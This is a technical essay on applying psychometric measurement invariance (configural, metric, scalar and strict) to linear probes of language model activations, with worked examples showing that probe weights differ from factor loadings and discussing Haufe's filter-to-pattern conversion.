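# Configural, metric and scalar invariance for linear probes of language model activations

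## Measurement invariance and linear probes

An instrument has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, attitudes and traits, test for it before they compare groups such as men and women, or people who answered a questionnaire in different languages. A linear probe is also a measuring instrument. It is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers often train a probe on one sort of text and apply it to another, which raises the same question of whether it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in both.

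Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe for moral wrongness on English texts. The probe turns each text into a single number, the projection. Neutral texts have a mean projection of 0 and texts about wrong acts have a mean of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The researcher classifies every text with a projection above 1 as being about a wrong act. If the projections are normally distributed, this threshold misclassifies about 2.3% of the texts in each class, so the probe works well in English. The researcher then runs the probe on two collections of forum posts and finds a mean projection of 0.4 for the English posts and 0.9 for the Spanish posts. The question is whether this difference means that the Spanish posts discuss wrong acts more often.

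The Spanish posts might be about wrong acts more often, but the averages alone can't establish this. On the English figures, an average of 0.4 means that 20% of the posts are about wrong acts, and 0.9 means 45%. But the Spanish average would also be 0.9 if only 20% of the Spanish posts were about wrong acts and every Spanish text projected 0.5 higher than an English text with the same content. It would also be 0.9 if 30% of the Spanish posts were about wrong acts and those posts averaged 3 instead of the 2 they average in English.

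Psychometrics has a series of conditions for telling them apart, and the main ones are configural, metric and scalar invariance. A brief search of preprints found no paper that applies the full series to probes, which come from research on the internals of neural networks. Applying it to probes therefore means combining established ideas from two fields and checking whether each condition carries over.

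### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of invariance appears in a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, considers an observed score X, a latent variable W that underlies it, and a variable V, such as sex or age, that picks out subpopulations. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly: verbal ability, for instance, or the amount of wrongness in a text. The score is measurement invariant with respect to V if

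F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all x, w and v, where F is the cumulative distribution function. Among individuals with the same latent value, then, knowing the group does not help anyone to predict the score. Meredith took the definition from a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh and showed that it amounts to independence of score and group, conditional on the latent variable.

Measurement invariance allows the groups to differ. Meredith assumes that W and V are related, since the problem would otherwise be trivial. Spanish posts may well contain more wrongness than English ones, and an invariant probe would show this. The definition only rules out a systematic difference in probe scores between Spanish and English texts that contain the same amount of wrongness.

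However, it covers the whole distribution of the score, including its spread as well as its average. Meredith gives the example of an employer choosing from a pool of applicants. If scores vary more in one group, equally qualified people from the two groups have different chances of selection. The wrongness probe can have the same problem. If neutral Spanish texts had a mean projection of 0, like the English ones, but a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them would pass the threshold instead of 2.3%.

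Meredith also cautions that invariance is relative to the chosen groups. A test can be invariant between the sexes but not across groups defined by both sex and age. Likewise, a probe found to be invariant between English and Spanish would need to be tested again if each language were split into news reports and chat messages.

### The factor model and the four rungs

To make the definition testable, psychometricians assume a model of how the latent variable produces the scores, usually a linear one:

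h = τ_g + λ_g η + ε, with Cov(ε) = Θ_g

The vector h holds the observed indicators, which in a questionnaire are one person's answers to the items. The latent variable is η, and the subscript g marks parameters that may differ between groups. The loading vector λ_g gives the change in each indicator when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ_g gives the expected indicators when η is zero. The residual ε is the remaining part of h and has covariance Θ_g. For an extraversion item such as "I feel comfortable around people", the loading is how steeply agreement rises with extraversion, and the intercept is the expected agreement of a person at the zero point of the extraversion scale.

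Each rung adds an equality to the one below it.

| Rung | Same in every group | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of latent variables and the pattern of their relations to the indicators | Only the form of the structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Relationships between η and other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ (thresholds, for categorical indicators) | Means of η |
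| Strict | Also the residual variances | Decisions at a fixed cut-off |

A little algebra shows why means need a higher rung than relationships. Let y be some other variable, such as the number of replies a post receives, and suppose that y is unrelated to the residuals. Within a group, Cov(h, y) = λ_g Cov(η, y). The intercept is a constant and drops out, so equal loadings are enough to put the groups on a par. The mean of the indicators in a group is τ_g + λ_g E_g[η], and here the intercept stays in. With equal loadings, two groups A and B differ by

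(τ_A − τ_B) + λ(E_A[η] − E_B[η])

and the whole difference belongs to the latent variable only if the first bracket is zero. Applied researchers draw the line in the same place. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of messages that encourage people to save water and energy, permits comparisons of path coefficients after metric invariance and of latent means after scalar invariance. For the forum posts, metric invariance would support the claim that wrongness attracts replies as strongly in Spanish as in English. The claim that Spanish posts contain more of it needs the scalar rung.

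Failure at that rung can sink a study. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, describe research on posttraumatic stress in soldiers before and after traumatic events in the wars in Afghanistan or Iraq. The thresholds of the items were so unstable that a comparison over time was virtually impossible, and the researchers recommended treating the two sets of scores as separate constructs. Exact equality of parameters, Van De Schoot and colleagues report, rarely holds in survey scales. (They use the word "strict" for exact equality in general, which is a wider sense than the fourth rung.)

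Meredith called the top two levels strong and strict factorial invariance. Psychometricians accept strong, or scalar, invariance for most purposes, but Meredith argued that fairness in employment and admissions testing requires strict invariance, for the reason shown in the employer example.

### How psychometricians test the rungs

The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, in which a researcher fits the factor model to all groups at once. The first model imposes only the configural pattern and leaves loadings and intercepts free in each group. The researcher then refits the model with the loadings constrained to be equal across groups, then also the intercepts, then also the residual variances. Each model is a special case of the one before, so the fit cannot improve, and the researcher tests at each step whether it worsens by more than chance would explain. The chi-square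 statistic measures the discrepancy between model and data. If the new constraints are true, the increase in this statistic follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the difference between the two models' degrees of freedom.

Meredith's address contains an example with 12 cognitive tests, 86 women and 71 men. Forcing the residual variances to be equal between the sexes gave a chi-square of 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom, an acceptable fit. When Meredith also forced what he calls unique means, which serve as intercepts here, to be equal, chi-square rose to 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom and the model no longer fitted (p = 0.002). He attributed one of the sex differences in unique means, on a test of general information, to the men's higher level of education. Influences outside the latent variable that shift a whole group's scores are a typical source of unequal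 intercepts.

In large samples the chi-square test becomes too sensitive. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, a study of a depression questionnaire, warns that it often rejects models that fit well. Most researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI) too, whose formula *Scale length does matter* gives as

CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_null − df_null)

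The null model in the denominator of the comparative fit index (CFI) assumes that the indicators are uncorrelated. By convention, the configural model should have a CFI of at least 0.95, and a drop of more than 0.01 from the configural to the metric model, or from the metric to the scalar model, counts against invariance.

The two criteria can give different results, as they do in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which used a language model to simulate questionnaire answers by men and women. The increases in the table come from subtraction.

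| Model | χ² (df) | Increase in χ² (df) | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 (520) | | 0.954 |
| Metric | 1151.36 (539) | 36.87 (19) | 0.953 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 (558) | 272.61 (19) | 0.932 |
| Strict | 1455.27 (583) | 31.30 (25) | 0.931 |

At the metric step, chi-square increases significantly (p < 0.01) but the CFI barely changes, so the chi-square test rejects equal loadings while the CFI rule accepts them. At the scalar step, both criteria reject equal intercepts, with the CFI falling by 0.021, about twice the permitted amount. The study nevertheless counted its hypothesis as supported, with "limited evidence for scalar invariance". Under the usual rule, comparing mean scores between the simulated men and women is not justified. The rule is also lenient here, because the figures imply a denominator of about 12,900 in the CFI formula, so the CFI falls by 0.01 only when chi-square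 rises by roughly 130 points more than the degrees of freedom.

The 0.01 limit has no deep justification. It comes from simulations, and the depression study found only a few, none with more than two groups. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, a review, also reports a stricter limit of 0.002. In simulations with that limit, samples of 400 had enough power to detect only large violations, while samples of 800 were adequate. The choice of criterion may also affect published results. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) found that studies which report indices such as the CFI tend to reach higher levels of invariance. About a third of the tests in their survey ended in partial invariance, where the researcher frees the parameters of some items and keeps the rest equal across groups. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe an alternative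 called approximate invariance, which uses a Bayesian model that allows small differences between groups and pulls them towards zero.

Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers tend to accept the configural model without testing it properly, even though every later comparison starts from that model. If it is wrong, so are the models built on it, and a small change in fit between them is poor evidence of invariance. The same objection applies to probes, because researchers can easily accept a good classification score in English without checking that their model of the concept is right.

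### Linear probes

For a probe, h is the activation, the vector of numbers that a language model computes at a given layer for a given text. In a large model, h has thousands of coordinates. The probe calculates w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and predicts "wrong act" if the result is positive, which means that the projection w·h exceeds the threshold −b. To train the probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model on them, records the activations, and fits w and b to the labels, often by logistic regression.

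A still simpler method subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numbers that language models give when asked to rate their own states, uses a version of this mean-difference direction. It averages activations from the residual stream (the running vector to which each block of the network adds its output) over chosen positions in the conversation, and takes the difference between the high and low poles of a concept. It then divides each coordinate of the difference by the variance in that coordinate and scales the result to length one. Gemma 3, one of the models studied, concentrates much of its variance in a single coordinate, and without the division the separation between the poles collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

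*Don't Ask* also has to choose a layer, and it picks the one with the largest Cohen's d, the difference between the two mean scores in units of their standard deviation. The English wrongness probe has a d of 4. Because the same texts are used to pick the layer and to calculate d, the value at the chosen layer is biased upward, as the paper acknowledges. Such choices affect w, which generally differs from the loading vector λ, and this difference makes metric invariance harder to interpret.

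All these recipes assume that a concept is a direction, so that texts with more wrongness have activations further along one line. The term λη in the factor model expresses the same assumption, which is the main reason to think that the ladder might carry over to probes. The assumption has a good record. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that researchers have used directions from probes to steer models as well as to measure them, by adding the direction to the hidden states. The paper calls these results largely descriptive, since they do not explain why a deep nonlinear network should lay out its information in this way, and it tries to derive the reason from the architecture. A probe that classifies English texts well is also evidence only about English, and the concept might have a different direction in Spanish.

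### Texts as persons, coordinates as items

When the ladder is applied to activations, texts are the persons, because each text has its own value of η. The coordinates of the activation are the items, because each is an indicator that may rise or fall with η. The group is the condition under which a researcher reads the model: a language, a prompt format, a register (such as news prose or chat) or a persona that the prompt tells the model to adopt.

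Multiplying the factor model by the probe weights gives the projection:

w·h = w·τ_g + (w·λ_g) η + w·ε

Let η be 0 for a neutral text and 1 for a text about a wrong act. In English, w·τ is then 0, w·λ is 2, and the standard deviation of w·ε is 0.5. The rival explanations of the higher Spanish average differ in the values they give w·τ and w·λ in Spanish. If every Spanish text projects 0.5 higher, w·τ is 0.5 and the intercepts differ. If Spanish texts about wrong acts average 3 while neutral ones stay at 0, w·λ is 3 and the loadings differ. If both quantities match their English values, the average is higher because the Spanish posts contain more wrongness.

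The equation also shows that a probe does not need full invariance. If the whole activation is invariant, so is every projection of it, but two languages can also give the same readings while differing greatly in directions orthogonal to w. Some difference in τ is expected, because a model has to represent which language it is processing. That difference matters to the user of a probe only to the extent that it lies along w.

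Nobody designed the coordinates to measure wrongness, as one would design questionnaire items, and they covary for many other reasons, whereas Meredith's factor model requires uncorrelated residuals. If Θ may take any form, a single-factor model can reproduce any covariance matrix, so information about λ has to come from the labels rather than from the covariances alone. Texts are more convenient than people in one respect, because a researcher can translate an English text into Spanish and so put nearly the same "person" into both groups. Checked translations can serve as anchor items, which here are texts assumed to have the same latent value in every group. The term comes from test construction, where the anchors are shared questions.

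Groups within one model also share a coordinate system. The same weights produce the Spanish and the English activations, so coordinate 17 at layer 20 is the same quantity in both, and a researcher can compare vectors directly if the layer and reading position match. Vectors from different models can't be compared this way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers two models that give identical outputs on all inputs and share a linear readout, the final step that turns hidden states into scores for words. Their last hidden states must be related by an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift), but they need not be equal. A researcher who compares probes across models must first estimate such a map, and errors in the estimate then mix with the differences being tested.

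Psychological work on language models more often uses a different mapping, in which the items are questionnaire items and each person is a model combined with a persona. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) prompted models to answer a personality questionnaire as a range of personas and collected 100 completed questionnaires in each setting. None of the models reproduced the five clean factors that human samples show. The personas also served a statistical purpose, because without them or some other way to vary the answers, the responses varied too little for factor analysis.

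That design tests whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in humans and in models. It treats a change of persona as a change of respondent, and therefore as a legitimate difference in η. If texts are treated as the respondents instead, a change of persona is a change of group. When the same text then gets a higher projection under a villain persona than under a neutral one, the difference counts as measurement bias rather than a legitimate difference in η, until someone shows otherwise.

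### Calls for invariance tests of language models

Several researchers have called for invariance tests of AI systems, mostly for their answers to questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give Meredith's definition and argue that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as a human trait until the human test has passed an invariance test. They call for the same testing when comparing models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training on law can raise a model's average without making it more intelligent in any general sense. They leave open whether a model is an individual or a population, the same uncertainty that produces the rival castings.

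Lin (2026) says in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that an instrument must show scalar invariance, or threshold invariance for ordinal answers, before anyone compares the mean scores of humans and models. Configural and metric invariance are necessary but insufficient. Lin treats variation between prompts mainly as a matter of reliability, but allows that invariance may also be needed when researchers compare scores across systematically varied sets of prompts and interpret the difference as a difference in the construct. Researchers who compare projections across languages or personas draw the same kind of inference, although Lin is writing about response scores. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, call for a measurement science of artificial agents, also based on behaviour. Their "probes" are controlled test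 situations and don't involve activations.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest work to the present subject, since it combines psychometric scales with activations. The model receives a human subject's answers to one scale and an item from a different scale. A ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) then predicts the subject's score on the second scale from the activation just before the model answers. For Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 such predictions were statistically significant, with a mean correlation of 0.29 between predicted and actual scores. A linear probe can therefore recover some information about the score. Invariance also requires that the same probe reading mean the same amount in every group, and it is disputed whether this requirement should apply to a concept like wrongness.

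## Why factor loadings and probe weights are different things

Metric invariance is a condition on the loading vector λ, the change in the activation per unit of wrongness. A linear probe goes in the opposite direction, using its weights w to predict the label from an activation. Training does not make w an estimate of λ, and the two generally differ because w also depends on everything else that makes activations vary. A researcher therefore generally cannot test for metric invariance by training one probe on English texts and another on Spanish texts and comparing their weights.

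### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, in brain recordings. They often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, such as imagining a movement of the left or the right hand, and then look at which sensors get large weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a sensor can get a large weight even when the brain region under it takes no part in the task. They give the hypothetical example of a surgeon who removes the wrong tissue after using classifier weights to decide where to cut.

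Their argument rests on a distinction between forward and backward models. A forward model expresses the recordings x in terms of the underlying signals s:

x = As + ε

Each column of A is an activation pattern, which shows how strongly one signal appears in each channel. This is the factor model without its intercept, and a column of A corresponds to λ. A backward model recovers the signals from the recordings:

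ŝ = Wᵀx

Each column of W is an extraction filter. A linear probe is a backward model with a single filter, w.

Suppose one channel records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, but the second channel contains none of the signal, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and we can't tell from a single weight which of the two it does.

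A channel that carries no information about the class on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best filter gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

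For linear models, a formula turns filters into patterns:

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the recordings and Σ_ŝ is that of the recovered signals. For a single probe the formula reduces to a = Σw / Var(w·h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over all texts. Each entry of Σw is the covariance of one coordinate with the projection w·h, so a coordinate has a large entry in the pattern a if it rises and falls with the projection, whatever its weight. In the heartbeat example, the formula turns the weights (1, −1) into the pattern (1, 0).

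Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. They mixed 10% signal with 60% of a distracting component and 30% noise. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the patterns that the formula computed from the weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were also large in an area without any signal, and consistently enough across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant, so stable weights don't prove that a coordinate responds to the concept.

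The conversion is now common in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and then uses only the absolute value of each entry, because class labels, penalties and correlated sources can affect the sign. A comparison of loadings between groups must keep the sign, because a coordinate that rises with wrongness in English and falls with it in Spanish would violate metric invariance.

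The formula's pattern will contain leftover noise if the filter extracts the signal poorly. And if two signals are correlated in the data, no linear method of this kind can separate them. For example, if a researcher's texts about wrong acts are also angrier than the neutral ones, the pattern will mix wrongness with anger.

### The best probe for two classes

The relation between w and λ has a simple form when the residuals are normally distributed. As before, η is 0 for a neutral text and 1 for a text about a wrong act. Let Θ be the same in both classes, and let π be the base rate, the share of texts with η = 1. The density of the activation h in a class is then proportional to

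exp[−½ (h − τ − λη)·Θ⁻¹(h − τ − λη)]

By Bayes' theorem, the log odds that a text is about a wrong act are the log odds of the base rate plus the log of the ratio of the two densities. The term h·Θ⁻¹h occurs in both densities and cancels, which leaves an expression linear in h:

log [P(η = 1 | h) / P(η = 0 | h)] = λ·Θ⁻¹(h − τ) − ½ λ·Θ⁻¹λ + log [π / (1 − π)]

This has the form w·h + b, with

w = Θ⁻¹λ

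b = −w·τ − ½ w·λ + log [π / (1 − π)]

No other classifier makes fewer errors under these assumptions. (If the two classes had different covariance matrices, the quadratic terms would not cancel, and the best boundary would be curved.) The weights point in the same direction as the loadings only if λ is an eigenvector of Θ, meaning that Θλ is a multiple of λ. They equal the loadings only if Θλ = λ, which is always true when Θ is the identity matrix. If λ is not an eigenvector, multiplying it by Θ⁻¹ turns it away from directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

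In psychometrics, the same weights maximize the reliability of a weighted sum of questionnaire items when the items' residuals are uncorrelated. Each item's weight is then its loading divided by its residual variance, which is Θ⁻¹λ for a diagonal Θ. *Measurement Invariance and Maximal Reliability* explores how this maximum may be linked to invariance across groups. Probe weights are therefore scoring weights in psychometric terms, and psychometricians don't test for metric invariance by comparing scoring weights.

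The first of the three terms in the bias removes the intercept, the second puts the threshold halfway between the class means, and the third moves the threshold according to the base rate. For example, suppose English activations have two coordinates, with τ = 0, λ = (1, 0) and Θ equal to the identity, so that w = (1, 0) and the class means project to 0 and 1. If half of the texts are about wrong acts, the threshold is 0.5. If only 20% are, the threshold rises to 1.89, which is above the mean of the wrong-act texts, and the probe finds only 19% of them. This threshold still gives the fewest errors possible with such a weak signal. Measurement invariance allows base rates to differ, so two groups can have different biases merely because wrong acts are rarer in one of them. Balancing the classes in the training set removes the third term.

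Since λ, Θ, τ and π determine the probe, a researcher with a good forward model can calculate the probe without training it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does something close to this by modelling activations as a linear combination of words and the roles they fill, such as subject or object, and inverting the model to obtain probe weights and a bias. The constructed probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones on digit sequences and simple sentences, but probes with quite different weights can have similar accuracy. The formula uses a pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one) and contains no noise covariance, so it need not give the same weights as training would.

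### Equal loadings, different probes

Let the Spanish activations have the same loadings as the English ones, λ = (1, 0), and the same residual variances of 1, but let the residuals of the two coordinates correlate at 0.8. This could happen if both coordinates also rise with anger and the Spanish posts vary more in how angry they are. Then

Θ⁻¹ = (1 / 0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

and w = (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate does not respond to wrongness in either language. In Spanish it gets a large negative weight because it carries much of the noise in the first coordinate, as the heartbeat channel did.

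The cosine of the angle between the English and Spanish weights is 1 / √1.64 = 0.78. A researcher who treated this as a measure of the similarity of the loadings would report that the concept has a somewhat different direction in Spanish, when the direction is exactly the same. If the English residuals correlated at −0.8 instead of zero, the cosine would fall to 0.22 with the loadings still equal. In principle, equal loadings are compatible with any cosine above −1, since any weights with w·λ > 0 are optimal for some covariance matrix.

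The Spanish probe's different weights make it more accurate on Spanish texts because they use the correlation. With equal base rates, it classifies 80% of Spanish texts correctly, while the English probe classifies 69% correctly in either language. The Spanish probe's accuracy falls to 65% on English texts, where the second coordinate only adds noise.

### Different loadings, identical probes

Now let the Spanish loadings be (1, 0.8), with the residuals still correlated at 0.8. Both coordinates rise with wrongness, so metric invariance fails. The weights are

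w = (1 / 0.36) × (1 − 0.64, −0.8 + 0.8) = (1, 0)

and the bias is −½ w·λ = −0.5 plus the base-rate term, exactly as in English.

The probe does not use the second coordinate, even though that coordinate responds to wrongness. In both classes, the expected value of the second coordinate given the first is 0.8 times the first. Once the first is known, the second adds no information about the label, so a good classifier leaves it out.

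| | λ | Noise correlation | w | b at equal base rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 69% |
| Spanish, same loadings | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (2.78, −2.22) | −1.39 | 80% |
| Spanish, different loadings | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 69% |

Metric invariance fails in the last row, but comparing the two probes or their accuracy could not reveal this. The probe's readings remain comparable across the two languages because the difference between the loadings, (0, 0.8), is orthogonal to w. But the model does not represent wrongness by the same direction in both languages, so using w to steer it in Spanish would push along the wrong direction.

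Two probes can have the same weights even if the concept is stronger in one set of activations than in the other. For example, multiplying λ and Θ by four leaves the weights Θ⁻¹λ unchanged, but each unit of wrongness then moves the activation four times as far. The bias would be some evidence of this change, because −½ w·λ also grows by a factor of four.

### The role of strict invariance

Equal probe weights are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for metric invariance. Equal weights require Θ_A⁻¹λ_A = Θ_B⁻¹λ_B. Equal loadings guarantee this for every possible loading vector only if the residual covariance matrices are also equal. If the matrices are proportional, equal loadings give weights with the same direction but different lengths. Equal residual covariance is a condition of strict invariance, two steps above metric invariance. A researcher who compares probe weights to test metric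 invariance is therefore testing a mixture of the metric and strict conditions, and cannot tell from the comparison which of them failed.

The strict condition is also much harder to meet for activations than for questionnaires. In Meredith's model the residuals are uncorrelated, so a 12-item test has 12 residual variances to compare. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has a residual covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. These entries depend on the collection of texts as well as the model, because the residual contains every feature other than wrongness that varies between the texts. Two English collections could give different probes for this reason alone. Meredith argued that bias in tests probably comes from additional latent variables irrelevant to what the test should measure, and an activation has many of these.

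A researcher can undo the effect of Θ by converting each probe into a pattern. For the Spanish weights, ΘW recovers the true loadings, which are (1, 0) in the example with equal loadings and (1, 0.8) in the example with different loadings. The total covariance Σ gives the same directions because it differs from Θ only by a term along λ. Haufe's formula gives the pattern per unit of projection, so the researcher recovers λ itself by also multiplying by the gap between the two classes' mean projections. Each group needs its own probe. In the example with equal loadings, if half the texts are about wrong acts, applying the formula to the English weights and the Spanish covariance gives a pattern proportional to (1.25, 0.8), whose cosine with the true loading is only 0.84. This happens because the English probe is not the best filter for Spanish noise, and the leftover noise ends up in the pattern.

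The formula also works in reverse. Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern estimated on one dataset can be used to compute a filter for another, if the datasets share the signal but differ in noise. Under metric invariance, a researcher can therefore estimate λ from labelled English texts and Σ from unlabelled Spanish texts, then use Σ⁻¹λ as the Spanish probe weights. In the example, this would give (1, −0.8) and, with the right threshold, raise accuracy from 69% to 80% without any Spanish labels. Setting that threshold requires the Spanish intercept, which metric invariance does not determine.

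In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far apart weights and patterns lie in real language models. They took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained logistic probes to predict this from the hidden state, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, or 150 in total. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference between the class means was 0.99. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because for some classifiers the two vectors coincide by algebra, and it can't show that either is free of confounding.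 But the low cosines between weights and patterns suggest that the gap between weights and loadings can be far wider than in the two-dimensional examples.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those versions was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights in the two models, and 0.99 for the patterns. Any two versions were trained on the same task and shared about three quarters of their training questions. A cosine of about 0.8 between the weights of an English and a Spanish probe could therefore arise without any difference between the languages.

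### What different probes estimate

Of the several estimators called "probes", the mean-difference direction comes closest to λ. Under the factor model, the average activation is τ + λ for wrong-act texts and τ for neutral texts, so the difference is λ, whatever Θ and the base rate are. This holds only if the residual has the same average in both classes, so wrong-act texts must not also be longer, angrier or more formal than neutral texts. If the "wrong" texts in one language describe worse acts than those in another, the latent gap in that language is more than one unit and the difference vector is proportionally longer.

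Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, so it estimates Θ⁻¹λ. Its activation pattern is exactly proportional to the mean difference, which explains the cosine of 0.99. *Don't Ask* uses an intermediate method, dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance. This corrects for coordinates that vary a lot but not for correlations, so for the Spanish activations with equal loadings it would give the direction (1, 0) rather than (1, −0.8).

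Logistic regression also estimates Θ⁻¹λ if the classes are normal with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove this in *The Geometry of Truth* for centred data, with class means at −θ and θ and a probe without a bias term. Real datasets of activations are often too small for this result to hold. A few hundred texts in thousands of coordinates can almost always be separated perfectly, and logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution. Its weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest texts on either side. The length of w and the size of b then give no information about the loadings. Discriminant analysis also fails, because the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

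Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, which changes what the probe estimates. With a ridge penalty of strength k, discriminant analysis gives the weights (Θ + kI)⁻¹λ, whose direction approaches that of the mean difference as k grows. For the Spanish activations with equal loadings, k = 1 gives weights proportional to (2, −0.8), and their cosine with the English weights rises from 0.78 to 0.93 even though the activations are the same. Mehrafarin and Konstas choose each probe's penalty by cross-validation. This is a sensible way to get accurate probes, but two probes' weights may then differ partly because their penalties differ.

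*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls support vector machines and mean-difference probes "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression "statistics-based". This grouping is misleading for questions of invariance. A linear support vector machine finds the maximum-margin separator, the same direction that unpenalised logistic regression approaches on separable data, so both produce filters, whereas the mean difference estimates a pattern.

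Marks and Tegmark prefer the mean difference partly because logistic regression tilts away from the concept direction when another feature overlaps with it. In their experiments, mean-difference probes classified about as well as logistic ones in the larger models, and adding the mean difference to the activations usually changed the model's answers more than adding the logistic direction did. They multiply the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ only when the test texts come from the same dataset as the training texts. That choice makes sense if one expects the loadings to carry over to new texts but not the noise, which psychometricians would call metric invariance without strict invariance.

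### Invariance in measurement and in prediction

Psychometricians have argued for decades over a similar confusion between prediction invariance and measurement invariance. A test has prediction invariance if the same regression equation predicts a criterion, such as job performance, from the test score in every group. This is easy to check because it involves only observed variables. Borsboom (2006) objects to researchers who compared the intelligence of races and nations and relied on prediction invariance as evidence that their tests were unbiased, without testing measurement invariance.

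Roger Millsap examined how the two kinds of invariance are related in a 1997 paper on the single-factor case. The main point takes only a little algebra. Let the test score be X = τ_x + λ_x η + ε_x and the criterion Y = τ_y + λ_y η + ε_y, with unrelated residuals, and let θ be the variance of ε_x. In a group where η has mean κ and variance φ, the regression of Y on X has the slope

β = λ_x λ_y φ / (λ_x² φ + θ)

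Suppose that all the measurement parameters are equal in groups A and B. The slopes still differ if φ differs. If φ is equal, the intercepts of the two regressions differ by

λ_y (1 − r)(κ_A − κ_B)

where r = λ_x² φ / (λ_x² φ + θ) is the reliability of the test. With a reliability of 0.8, λ_y = 1 and latent means one unit apart, the gap is 0.2. So if the test and the criterion both depend on η, measurement and prediction invariance can hold together only if the groups have the same latent mean and variance, or if the test contains no error. When the latent distributions differ and the test is imperfect, a finding of prediction invariance is evidence that some measurement parameter differs between the groups. Millsap went on to study regression intercepts in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998), which gives two theorems on when they can differ even though factorial invariance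 holds.

In probing, the activation h corresponds to the test and the label to the criterion. A probe trained in each group estimates the probability of the label given the activation, so comparing the trained probes checks prediction invariance. If measurement invariance holds, h has the same distribution in both groups for each value of η. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the label given h can then differ only through the base rate, whether or not the activations are normally distributed. The two kinds of invariance hold together if the base rates are equal or if the activation reveals the class without error. If the base rates differ, full invariance still gives the same best weights in both groups, but the biases differ by the difference in the log odds of the base rates. This is a milder discrepancy than in Millsap's case, where the slope may differ too. His result applies more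 directly to regression probes for continuous scores, such as the ridge regressions in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, whose slopes depend on how much the trait varies in each group.

Suppose, for example, that the wrongness probe with class means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is fully invariant, and that 20% of the English posts and 45% of the Spanish posts are about wrong acts. A projection of exactly 1 is equally likely under either class, so the probability that a post with that projection is about a wrong act equals the base rate, which is 20% in English and 45% in Spanish. A researcher who expects the same projection to imply the same probability in both languages may wrongly conclude that the probe is biased. With these base rates and equal loadings and residuals, the probabilities would agree only if every Spanish text projected about 0.15 higher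 than an English text with the same content, which would violate scalar invariance.

The criterion also has measurement parameters. If Spanish annotators apply a stricter standard of wrongness than English ones, the labels are not invariant, so the probes will differ even when the activations are invariant.

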